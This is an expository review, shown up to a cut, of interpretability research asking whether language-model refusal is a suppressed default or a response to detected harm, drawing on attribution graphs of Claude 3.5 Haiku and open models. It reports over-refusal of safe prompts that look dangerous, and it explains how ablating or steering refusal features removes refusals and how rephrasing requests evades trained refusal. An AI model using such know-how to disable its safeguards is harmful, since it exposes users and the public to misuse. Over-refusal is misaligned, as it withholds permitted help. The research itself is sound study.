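# Is Refusal in Language Models a Suppressed Default or a Response to Harm?

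## The two accounts of refusal and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies that turn one into a chat assistant also train it to decline some requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions or for facts about a person the model knows nothing about. This behaviour, called refusal, is one of the main protections against misuse of these systems. It is also unusually easy to study, because the first few words of a reply usually show whether the model is answering or declining.

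There are two kinds of explanation for how the network makes that choice. According to the default account, a chat model declines by default and answers only when signs of a safe or answerable request suppress the refusal. According to the added-response account, it answers unless signs of trouble, chiefly harm, add a refusal. The accounts make different predictions about a harmful request disguised so unusually that the network recognises nothing about it, good or bad. Under the default account the model would decline, whereas under the added-response account it would answer because it had detected no harm.

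### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the network learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining alone does little to make it decline anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about any such person, but sentences like this usually end with the name of a sport, so it guessed one.

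Developers then fine-tune the network on a much smaller set of example conversations. They wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When Lindsey and colleagues put the Batkin question into this format, the reply was an apology for finding no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The same network had produced a guess in the earlier trial and a refusal in this one, and apart from small changes of wording, the only difference was the move from loose text to a chat.

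Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. The model first learns to imitate good replies to risky prompts (supervised fine-tuning). It then writes its own replies, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score (reinforcement learning). Up to the reasoning model o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a flat refusal scores lower than a safe reply that includes something useful. Experiments on the mechanism of refusal mostly study models that still refuse flatly, which makes refusals easy to count. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a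 refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

Models can use the same stock phrases to refuse for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the two together give off a toxic gas, though it will advertise either one alone. This is a safety refusal, in which the model declines because the request is harmful or against policy. The apology about Michael Batkin is a knowledge refusal, in which the model declines because it lacks the information. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of refusals, makes the same distinction in its title and puts missing information under "cannot". The two kinds can look nearly identical on the surface. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts from shared templates, one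 of which asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should decline for lack of knowledge if the person is fictional, and for safety if the person is real and the number is private. As Son and colleagues point out, researchers had mostly studied the two kinds separately, which makes it easy to mistake a finding about one kind for a finding about refusal in general.

### Looking inside the network

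The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within a position. Both parts add their output to the running vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

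This running vector is the residual stream, an idea researchers usually trace to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a later layer that shapes the reply can use whatever an early layer adds about the request.

A vector can also be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and we can measure how far it points in any direction. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one of them, the refusal direction, makes a model refuse less, and that adding it causes the model to refuse.

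Single neurons are harder to interpret, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the residual stream as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a pattern of activity that ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as a city or a kind of weapon. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation and may be too coarse.

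A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not how one state leads to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to trace those steps. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and imitates its output using sparse features, so researchers can follow how one feature affects another. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features, each reading from the residual stream at one layer and able to write to all later layers.

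Researchers can use a transcoder to draw an attribution graph, which shows, for one prompt, which active features raised or lowered which others and the output. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), one feature's contribution to another is its activity times the weight of the connection, and can be positive or negative. A feature becomes active if the sum of the contributions to it passes a threshold. The graph takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them, and it contains "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real network that has to be confirmed by experiment.

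Two interventions do most of this work. Ablation removes a feature, direction or component to see what changes. For a direction r of length one, Arditi and colleagues subtract from the stream x whatever part of it lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

If refusal stops, the direction was necessary for it on those prompts. Steering adds a chosen vector v, at a strength α, to the activity h:

h′ = h + αv

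If refusal starts, the vector was sufficient to produce it. Neither result shows that the network uses the same mechanism on other prompts, and a large enough α can push the network into states that no real prompt produces.

### What "default" means

The default account holds that the chat setting alone drives refusal, and that other features must cancel this drive before the model answers. "Default" here does not mean the most frequent response, which for chat models is answering. Refusal would still be the default if other features cancelled the drive in ninety-nine conversations out of a hundred.

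The two accounts differ in the way that two kinds of brake do. On many heavy lorries, a spring clamps the parking brake and compressed air holds it off. On an ordinary car, the foot brake is off until the driver presses the pedal. Both vehicles spend most of the day rolling and stop at red lights. But the lorry stops if its air line fails, while the car keeps rolling if its pedal comes loose.

The default account became popular because of a finding about knowledge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described refusing to answer as Claude's default behaviour, because Lindsey and colleagues had found a "can't answer" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that features for familiar names suppress. The same may not hold for harmful requests, since a model could decline by default when it lacks facts but still need to detect harm before refusing on safety grounds.

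### The two accounts in numbers

A toy formula makes the disagreement precise. Let a request receive a refusal score:

score = baseline + harm features − benign features

The model refuses when the score is above zero and answers otherwise. The baseline is the contribution of features that are active in any dialogue between a user and an assistant. Harm features raise the score and benign features lower it. The same formula applies to knowledge refusals, but features for unfamiliar things replace the harm features, features for known answers replace the benign ones, and the baseline may have a different value.

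The formula is an illustration, and no network computes it. It resembles the features in an attribution graph, which also add up positive and negative inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. But a real network does this many thousands of times, in layers, and some of its features change what others do.

Suppose the default account is right and the baseline is +2. On an ordinary request, such as one for a soup recipe, benign features subtract 5, so the score is 2 − 5 = −3 and the model answers. On a harmful request, the benign features are inactive, so the score stays at +2 and the model refuses without any contribution from harm features.

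Now suppose the added-response account is right and the baseline is −3. The request for a soup recipe activates no features that affect refusal, so the score stays at −3 and the model answers. The harmful request activates harm features that add 5, so the score rises to −3 + 5 = +2 and the model refuses.

An ordinary request scores −3 and a harmful one +2 on both accounts, so someone who only sends these two kinds of prompt and reads the replies can't learn which account is true, however many replies they collect. Other baselines also fit these scores. If the baseline is b, benign features must subtract b + 3 to bring an ordinary request to −3, and harm features must add 2 − b to bring a harmful one to +2. Any b from −3 to +2 satisfies both conditions. The two accounts are the ends of that range, and any baseline between them is a mixed case, in which both benign and harm features matter.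 With a baseline of −1, for example, benign features subtract 2 and harm features add 3.

Safe prompts that look dangerous do not help much either. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each, and then tested them on 250 such prompts from XSTest. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6 percent of them as a base model and 59.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Gemma-2-9B went from 0.4 to 36 percent with the same method, but only to 0.8 percent when the training examples included written reasoning about whether the request was safe. Refusals rose in most of the nine combinations of model and method.

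Both accounts can explain why a model refuses a harmless request that contains alarming words. On the default account, the wording leaves the benign features with little to respond to, so they subtract 1 instead of the usual 5, and the score is 2 − 1 = +1. On the added-response account, the alarming words activate harm features by mistake, these add 4, and the score is −3 + 4 = +1. The model may have a raised default that makes it more likely to refuse any request, but this result alone doesn't show that it does.

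An attribution graph can miss the difference too. The soup recipe scores −3 on both accounts, and a feature is inactive when its inputs sum to less than its threshold. The graphs show only active features, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method, so a refusal that other features have suppressed does not appear unless a researcher already suspects it and adds it. One remedy they suggest is to look for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. On the default account, the features that produce refusal should be in that position during every ordinary conversation.

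### Three tests

Examining the baseline itself, with nothing added or subtracted, would distinguish the two accounts. There are three ways to do this.

- **Harm removal.** Ablate the harm features on a harmful request and see whether refusal disappears.
- **Benign removal.** Ablate the benign features on an ordinary request and see whether refusal appears.
- **Neutral request.** Give the model a chat prompt with neither harmful nor clearly benign content and see where it starts from.

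The table gives the scores for each account, before and after the intervention, and for the mixed case with a baseline of −1.

| Test | Default account (baseline +2) | Added-response account (baseline −3) | Mixed case (baseline −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removal | +2 → +2, still refuses | +2 → −3, answers | +2 → −1, answers |
| Benign removal | −3 → +2, refuses | −3 → −3, still answers | −3 → −1, still answers |
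| Neutral request | +2, refuses | −3, answers | −1, answers |

With a baseline of −1, the mixed case produces the same pattern of refusals as the added-response account. (With a baseline of +1, it would match the default account.) The accounts differ in how much the score shifts. In the mixed case, removing either the harm features or the benign features changes the score, whereas only removing the benign features changes it on the default account, and only removing the harm features does on the added-response account. An experiment should therefore record something finer than whether the model refuses, such as the probability that the reply opens with the first word of an apology. The benign features in the mixed case can still determine whether the model refuses, even though removing them from an ordinary request never makes it refuse. For example, a mildly harmful request that adds 2 to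 the baseline of −1 gives a score of +1, and the model refuses. If the same request appears in a reassuring context that activates the benign features, the score falls to −1 and the model answers.

In the toy formula, the three tests are equivalent because each reduces the score to the baseline. In a real network they can give different results because the inputs are not independent. The most serious problem for harm removal would be if harm features work by suppressing benign ones. Suppose the default account is true, with a baseline of +2, and the model is asked for the advertisement for bleach and ammonia. The benign features for advertising and household cleaning would normally subtract 5, but the harm features suppress them, so the score stays at +2 and the model refuses. Ablating the harm features restores the benign ones, so the score drops to −3 and the model writes the advertisement.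 The added-response account predicts the same result, even though refusal is the default in this case. Ablating the benign features as well would distinguish the two accounts. Under the default account, the score would return to +2 and the model would refuse again, while under the added-response account it would still answer.

The opposite result is also ambiguous. If the model still refuses after the researcher removes the harm features, the default account may be right, or the researcher may have missed some of those features. The second explanation is plausible because current dictionaries fail to capture much of the network's activity.

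Benign removal may take out so much of the network's activity that the model produces nonsense or hedges for reasons unrelated to any default. A sensible control is to remove an equal amount of unrelated activity and check that this does not also cause refusal. The wording of the new refusal also matters. If the model declines to give a soup recipe and says it lacks the information, the experiment has uncovered a default for knowledge refusals, but it has not shown whether safety refusals are also a default.

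The neutral request seems the cleanest of the three because it leaves the network intact, but neutral requests are hard to find. Almost anything a person might type has a subject, and almost any subject is recognisably harmless or recognisably not. An empty message has no subject, but it is so unlike normal use that a reply to it proves little. Neutral requests are easier to find for knowledge refusals. A question about which sport a man nobody has heard of plays contains no harm and has no known answer, so it is about as close to neutral as a natural question can be.

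## Why some models decline by default when a name is unknown

Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed Michael Batkin's sport when the question appeared outside a chat, but apologised when the same question came in a chat. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a circuit in which the chat format itself makes the model more likely to decline. This is still the best evidence for the default account, but it comes from one model. Experiments on models with publicly available weights show that some decline when they meet an unfamiliar name, while others make up an answer.

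### The can't-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graph for the Batkin question covers the step where the model produces the first token of its apology. Features related to sports activate others that make the model more likely to name a sport, and if nothing counteracted them, the model would guess. The can't-answer features, which are active when the assistant says it lacks the information or challenges a question's premise, make "I apologize" more likely. On this prompt their effect is stronger, so the model apologizes instead of guessing.

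Chat-format features, which are active in any dialogue between a user and an assistant, directly activate the can't-answer features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the can't-answer features are therefore active in every chat unless something suppresses them, and they call the model "skeptical of user requests by default". Features for unfamiliar names also activate the can't-answer features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names both activate these unfamiliar-name features, which suggests that the unfamiliar-name features too switch on for any name until the model recognises it.

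Recognizing a name inhibits the model's default of declining. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate known-entity features, which respond to people and things the model has facts about, and known-answer features, which respond to questions it can answer. Both groups inhibit the can't-answer features, which are either inactive on this prompt or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. The model then replies "Basketball" instead of apologizing.

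The graph shows that the chat format contributes to the refusal. The default account requires the chat format to be enough on its own, but the Batkin prompt can't show this because the unfamiliar-name features also contribute. In the toy formula, a baseline of +2 and a contribution of +1 from the unfamiliar name give a score of +3, but so do a baseline of −1 and a contribution of +4. The model apologises in both cases, but declines by default only in the first. A question about an unknown person is therefore a less neutral test of the default, because the network seems to represent unfamiliarity itself.

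### Interventions on the circuit

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the real model. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

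The Jordan experiment is a benign-removal test, and its result points towards the default account but doesn't settle the matter. The replies sound unsure but are not refusals, though the question asks for a one-word answer, which leaves little room for an apology. A bigger problem is that the intervention may be strong enough to make a mixed case look like a default. Lindsey and colleagues generally inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which goes further than removing it. In the toy formula's mixed case, the baseline is −1 and the known-answer features subtract 2. Setting those features to zero brings the score to −1, and the model still answers. Setting them to minus twice their original value turns the −2 into +4, so the score rises to +3 and the model refuses.

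Lindsey and colleagues had to make their interventions strong compared with the features' normal activity, and they take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. When they also intervened on the can't-answer and unfamiliar-name features, most of the results fitted the circuit, but some did not. For instance, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was apparently not enough to cause a refusal. This is consistent with the default account, since the features for Jordan would still have been suppressing the can't-answer features. But it counts against a simpler account in which activating the unfamiliar-name features is always enough to cause a refusal.

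The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. It holds the features in the layers before a chosen point at their altered values, so the effect of one feature on another within those layers has to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues treat the model's reply, which is not guaranteed to match, as the most important check.

### Familiar names without known answers

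Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it replied that it was sorry but had no reliable information about a specific paper.

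The Batson refusal works much like the Batkin one. Features for the assistant and two features for unknown names activate the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features is active. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt are active, though more weakly than on that prompt, and they suppress the can't-answer features. When the researchers substantially inhibited these known-answer and known-entity features, the can't-answer features became more active and the model eventually refused.

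This is the clearest case of benign removal in the study because it ends in an actual refusal. The model could not name a paper by Karpathy, but recognising his name was enough to suppress the refusal. A model that declines by default can therefore still make things up about names it recognises.

### Features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models fill in facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

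They then looked at sparse-autoencoder features on the last token of each name. For every feature they computed a score:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To find features for known names, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for each of the four types of entity and ranked features by their lowest score, so a feature that worked only for films would rank badly. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-entity feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". To check the features, the researchers tested them on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53 percent of the songs and the known-entity feature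 on 6 percent.

In the refusal experiments, the researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined some of them without any intervention. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100 percent for all four entity types, while steering with the known-entity feature lowered them only slightly. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but smaller effects, except that steering with the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all in Llama.

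Later work often groups these results with those on Claude, but they fit the added-response account at least as well as the default account. If refusal were the default, it should persist after the unfamiliarity signal is removed, and here it mostly did not. The known-entity feature should also have the stronger effect, since on the default account it is what allows the model to answer. The default account could still be right if the chat format pushes towards refusal along the same direction as the unfamiliar name does, because altering the weights would then have removed both at once. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

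Gemma 2 2B also answers some questions that it should decline if declining is its default. Ferrando and colleagues asked it where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born, and it answered Berlin. It declined only after they added the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 200. Their main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the size of the residual stream at those layers, so ordinary questions may never produce the state in which the model refused almost every time.

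Certain attention heads (the units that make up a model's attention layers) retrieve facts about a name from the position where it appears. When the unknown-entity feature is strong, these heads attend to that position less. Steering with the feature may therefore also cause some refusals indirectly, by leaving the model without the facts it needs to answer.

### Models that answer when they do not know

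*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared three small open models on the same 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts and 153 about obscure ones from before the models' training cutoff, and 488 are about later events. A model that doesn't know the answer can refuse, or it can confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer.

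Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff. On questions about earlier events, it gave 156 wrong answers. For example, it named Theodore Roosevelt as the president of the United States from 1909 to 1913, instead of William Howard Taft.

Some of the replies counted as refusals may have been wrong answers. When Kazei asked who was US attorney general in February 2025, the model replied that there was no attorney general at that time. The model graded its own replies and counted this one as a refusal. A stricter grader, a Gemini model with web search, judged 38 of the 147 refusals to be wrong answers.

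The other two models refused more often. Kazei also gave the models questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata facts. The first column of figures below covers only questions that a model did not answer correctly, and the other two columns cover all questions.

| Model | Refused, of post-cutoff failures | Refused on PopQA | Refused on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
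| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | at most 5 replies | at most 5 replies |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 62.9% | 31.5% |

Kazei concludes that Qwen, unlike Claude, attempts an answer by default and refuses only when something in the question triggers a refusal, apparently a recent date. Kazei groups Llama and Gemma with Claude as models that decline by default, citing Ferrando and colleagues. Gemma's place in that group is hard to accept, because Ferrando and colleagues' results do not establish a default of refusal, and Kazei's own run of Gemma 2 2B produced hardly any refusals on PopQA or TriviaQA.

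The 97.5 percent figure for Llama also calls for caution, because nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, and 330 of the 488 come from files that Kazei wrote to elicit refusals. Llama may therefore be reacting to the date, which would make these refusals an added response rather than a default. Kazei's totals imply that Llama declined only about 25 of the 57 pre-cutoff questions it failed. The 62.9 percent figure on PopQA is better evidence that Llama readily declines, because that set was not built around recent events.

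### Does post-training decide the default?

Kazei suggests that the default depends on post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Supporting this claim requires showing that Qwen answers by default and that post-training is why it differs from Llama.

Some evidence for the first point comes from Kazei, who searched a sparse-autoencoder dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marks confabulated answers but found only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. For refusals, there was a clear candidate. It was active on every refusal, and adding it made the model open with "As", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei infers that confabulation is what the ordinary answering process produces when a fact is missing.

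This is weak evidence, as Kazei partly acknowledges. Qwen's developers trained the dictionary on the base model, before chat training, and the dictionary captures only about half of the variance in the chat model's activity at the point Kazei examined. A feature for confabulation could easily be in the half it misses.

The default account doesn't predict a feature for confabulation, so a better dictionary would not fix the argument. In Claude, the features that suppress refusal are active both for Jordan, where the answer is right, and for Karpathy, where it is wrong. The equivalent in Qwen would be a feature that is active whenever the model attempts an answer and less active when it refuses. Kazei found such features. The ones that best distinguish wrong answers from refusals respond to attempts and formatting, and are active on both right and wrong answers. They may only reflect how an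 answer usually begins, or they may be suppressing a refusal. Ablating them would help to decide, but Kazei reports no such experiment.

Kazei also steered Qwen away from refusal. At a strength of 1.2 times the size of the residual stream, 77 percent of refusals became wrong answers, while most correct answers stayed correct. Both accounts predict this result. The intervention cancels the refusal just before the model produces its first word, so it reveals little about what caused the refusal.

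Qwen's behavior is more persuasive evidence than what is missing from the dictionary. Qwen declined none of the earlier questions, but that isn't decisive because most of them mention familiar things, such as the American presidency or the Academy Awards. As the Karpathy case shows, familiarity can suppress a default refusal even when the model lacks the answer. PopQA is a harder test for the default account because it includes many obscure facts. Qwen answered only about 16 percent of its questions correctly but declined just 39 of 2,264, so if Qwen has a default of declining, almost everything suppresses that default.

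Kazei can rule out size as the main explanation, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but refused only 1.6 percent of PopQA questions. Training is a more likely explanation. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that generates refusals for questions the model would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no counterpart in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, but Gemma did have some training of this kind. Ferrando and colleagues quote its developers as saying that training data which encouraged refusals improved factual accuracy. If anything, this helps Kazei's argument, since Gemma refuses post-cutoff questions more than Qwen and less than Llama.

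Still, the three models come from different companies and differ in pretraining data and architecture, not just in one training stage. Kazei grants that the effects of model family and training recipe have not been separated. To separate them, one could train the same base model with two recipes that differ only in their examples of refusal, then compare the results.

Ferrando and colleagues provide some independent evidence that post-training plays a role. They found their features with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same features influence refusals in the chat model. So pretraining already gives a network some way to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning appears to connect this to refusal. Suppose developers reward a model for declining questions about unknown people and answering questions about known ones. The model could learn a circuit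 in which unfamiliar names trigger a refusal, or one in which refusal is the default in every chat and familiar names suppress it. Both would earn the same reward on the training examples, so post-training may well determine whether a model declines without the developers having chosen which circuit makes it do so.

### The three tests applied to knowledge refusal

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well a panel of many models recognises names, using a version of the neutral-request test with unfamiliar names. Some of the models often reply that they don't know, while the others never refuse and always produce a confident biography. Llama and Qwen differ in the same way, so evidently not every chat model acquires a default of declining.

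Recent commercial models mostly answer that they don't recognise invented names, according to *When the Text Is Silent* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise about 5 percent of them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise between 14 and 20 percent. But it is easier for a model to deny knowing a person when asked whether it recognises them than when asked where they were born.

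The closest thing to a benign-removal test on open models comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that have no definite answer or whose accompanying text leaves out the necessary information. They measured each model's inclination just before its first word:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token

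A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The researchers identified the attention heads and MLP layers that support answering and those that support declining. When they removed the parts that support answering, 31.7 percent of cases flipped from declining to answering, and 3.4 percent flipped the other way. This is the opposite of what the default account predicts, which is that removing those parts should uncover refusals.

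This is evidence against a default of declining in those models, but it is weaker than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues classified a part as supporting answering if it favoured answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a part may still favour declining when a question is unanswerable, and removing it would then remove refusals too. Their unanswerable questions also lack information in a different way from a question about an unknown person, so the model may handle the two differently.

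The same study found that the push towards answering builds through roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, even on questions that the model ends up declining, and the margin swings towards refusal only after that. This looks like a correction to an answer already under way, although a push from the chat format could also take effect late.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones. For knowledge refusals, removing the signal that a name is unfamiliar corresponds to harm removal.

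| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | Declines for Batkin and Batson | Llama 3.2 3B often declines; Qwen3-1.7B almost always answers; Gemma 2 2B declines some questions and answers others |
| Benign removal | Unsure replies for Jordan and a refusal for Karpathy, both under strong intervention | More answers and fewer refusals across ten models, on unanswerable questions |
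| Removal of the unfamiliarity signal | Interventions on unfamiliar-name features mostly fit the circuit | Refusals fall in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |

Claude fits the default account best, provided that its refusals would also appear under gentler interventions. Qwen seems to answer unless something triggers a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B is the most useful model to examine next, because it declines so often and its weights are open. Kazei measured how often it refuses and found a direction associated with its refusals, but did not trace what causes them. If Llama's chat-format features drive refusal directly, as they appear to in Claude, a second model from a different developer would support the default account.

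## How harmful content in a request leads to a refusal

When Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised for knowing nothing about Michael Batkin, the refusal came from features for the chat format and for an unfamiliar name. Its safety refusals begin with features for particular dangers. In the two that Lindsey and colleagues traced, these features activate more general harmful-request features, which activate refusal features, and those make "I" the likely first word of the reply. The chat format also contributes to these refusals, and the suppressed-default and response-to-harm accounts differ on whether it would produce one without the danger features.

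### From a specific danger to the word "I"

The request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia is a useful test because the model has to combine two individually harmless things to detect the danger. Lindsey and colleagues traced the attribution graph backwards from "I", the first token of the reply. Claude's refusals usually start with "I apologize", so this token is a reasonable proxy for the decision to refuse.

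Features for the words "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. Those danger features activate harmful-request features, which respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a user asks an assistant for something. The harmful-request features then activate features for an assistant that ought to refuse, which activate features that promote "I" as the start of a refusal. The researchers sorted the features into these groups by hand and say the boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy.

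The graph for "How do I make a bomb?" is similar. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These features, together with features for requests and for human–assistant dialogue, activate the harmful-request and refusal features, and the reply again begins with "I".

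All of this happens before the model has written anything. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, and that text can change whether they refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that holding the chain of thought fixed removed much of the variation in whether a model refused. The two graphs therefore describe models that reply without first writing a chain of thought.

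In the bleach graph, the danger features also support features for warning the user, but features for the assistant and for refusal inhibit the warning features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training pushed the model so strongly towards its stock apology that the apology displaced a warning, which might have been more appropriate. They call the apology the "default refusal", meaning the model's usual wording when it objects, not that it objects by default.

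### Removing parts of the chain

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by ablating three groups of features in the real model and recording its replies to the same request.

| Features ablated | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, but eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful requests | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human–assistant dialogue | Warns the user immediately, without the stock refusal |

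The first two rows are harm-removal tests, and the refusal disappears in both. The first row still shows a late warning because the researchers did not ablate anything on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply, so the danger features could become active again there. The second row suggests that recognising a danger and refusing because of it are separate steps, since the model no longer refused but still wrote about the danger.

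If refusal is the default, it should have survived both ablations, because the chat format was still present. But both again set the features to a negative multiple of their original activity, here minus two or three. If the baseline is +2 and the harm features add only 1, a multiple of minus three would bring the score to −1, and the model would answer even though refusal is its default. Setting the features to exactly zero would be more informative.

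The graph contains an unbroken path of positive contributions from the danger features to "I", which is evidence that harm features don't work only by suppressing benign ones. If they did, the refusal features would have to get their positive input from somewhere else, most likely from the chat format. Harm features could still suppress benign features while also contributing positively to refusal.

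Without any intervention on the model, Claude will write an advertisement for either chemical alone but refuses to write one for the two together, although the chat format and nearly all the words of the request are the same. The added-response account explains this easily, since the danger features activate only when both chemicals are present. On the default account, the benign features for cleaning and advertising must cancel the refusal when the request names one chemical but not when it names both. That could happen if the danger features suppress the benign ones, but this explanation is more complicated.

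### What fine-tuning connects

Two graphs can't show that the model handles harmful requests the same way in general, but the transcoder also provides global weights, which estimate how strongly one feature affects another across all prompts. Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed these connections backwards to features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination and blackmail, which are not specific to chats. Following the connections forwards, they found refusal features in deeper layers.

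They then drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing refusal, and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and the global weights connect them strongly to one another. The features fall loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no detector.

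The features for particular harms are mostly active on text like the pretraining data, whereas the harmful-request features are mostly active in chats. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. They suggest that the model learns many separate categories of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these categories to general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal.

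The evidence from the dictionaries is fairly weak. A dictionary can only learn features for things that occur in its training text, and ordinary text contains few examples of assistants refusing requests. A dictionary trained on ordinary text would therefore contain few refusal features even if the network had them.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is a better test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary research notes, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, the model was correct only 48.1 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The base model, which has had only pretraining, answered every question correctly despite the statement. So fine-tuning made the harmful purpose affect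 the answer, although the researchers leave open whether the base model already contained some of the mechanism.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a general set of instructions and replies, varying the safety examples. One version had no safety examples, one had only examples phrased as commands, and one had examples in many grammatical forms. They gave each version harmful requests and counted a request as answered if at least one of ten replies was harmful.

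| Safety examples in training | Harmful commands answered | Highest share answered in any grammatical form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Many forms | 23% | 23% |

Training on commands taught the model to refuse commands, but it still answered most of the same requests when they were phrased in the grammatical form it was worst at refusing. This is direct evidence that the examples in fine-tuning determine which properties of a request lead to a refusal. However, some of the tendency to refuse may come from pretraining or from the rest of the instruction data, because even the model trained without safety examples gave no harmful answer to 62 percent of the commands in ten attempts at each.

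If training adds refusal as a new response, that response does not necessarily depend on whether a request is harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that harmless wording in the training examples can become a trigger for refusal.

### Harm features and refusal features in open models

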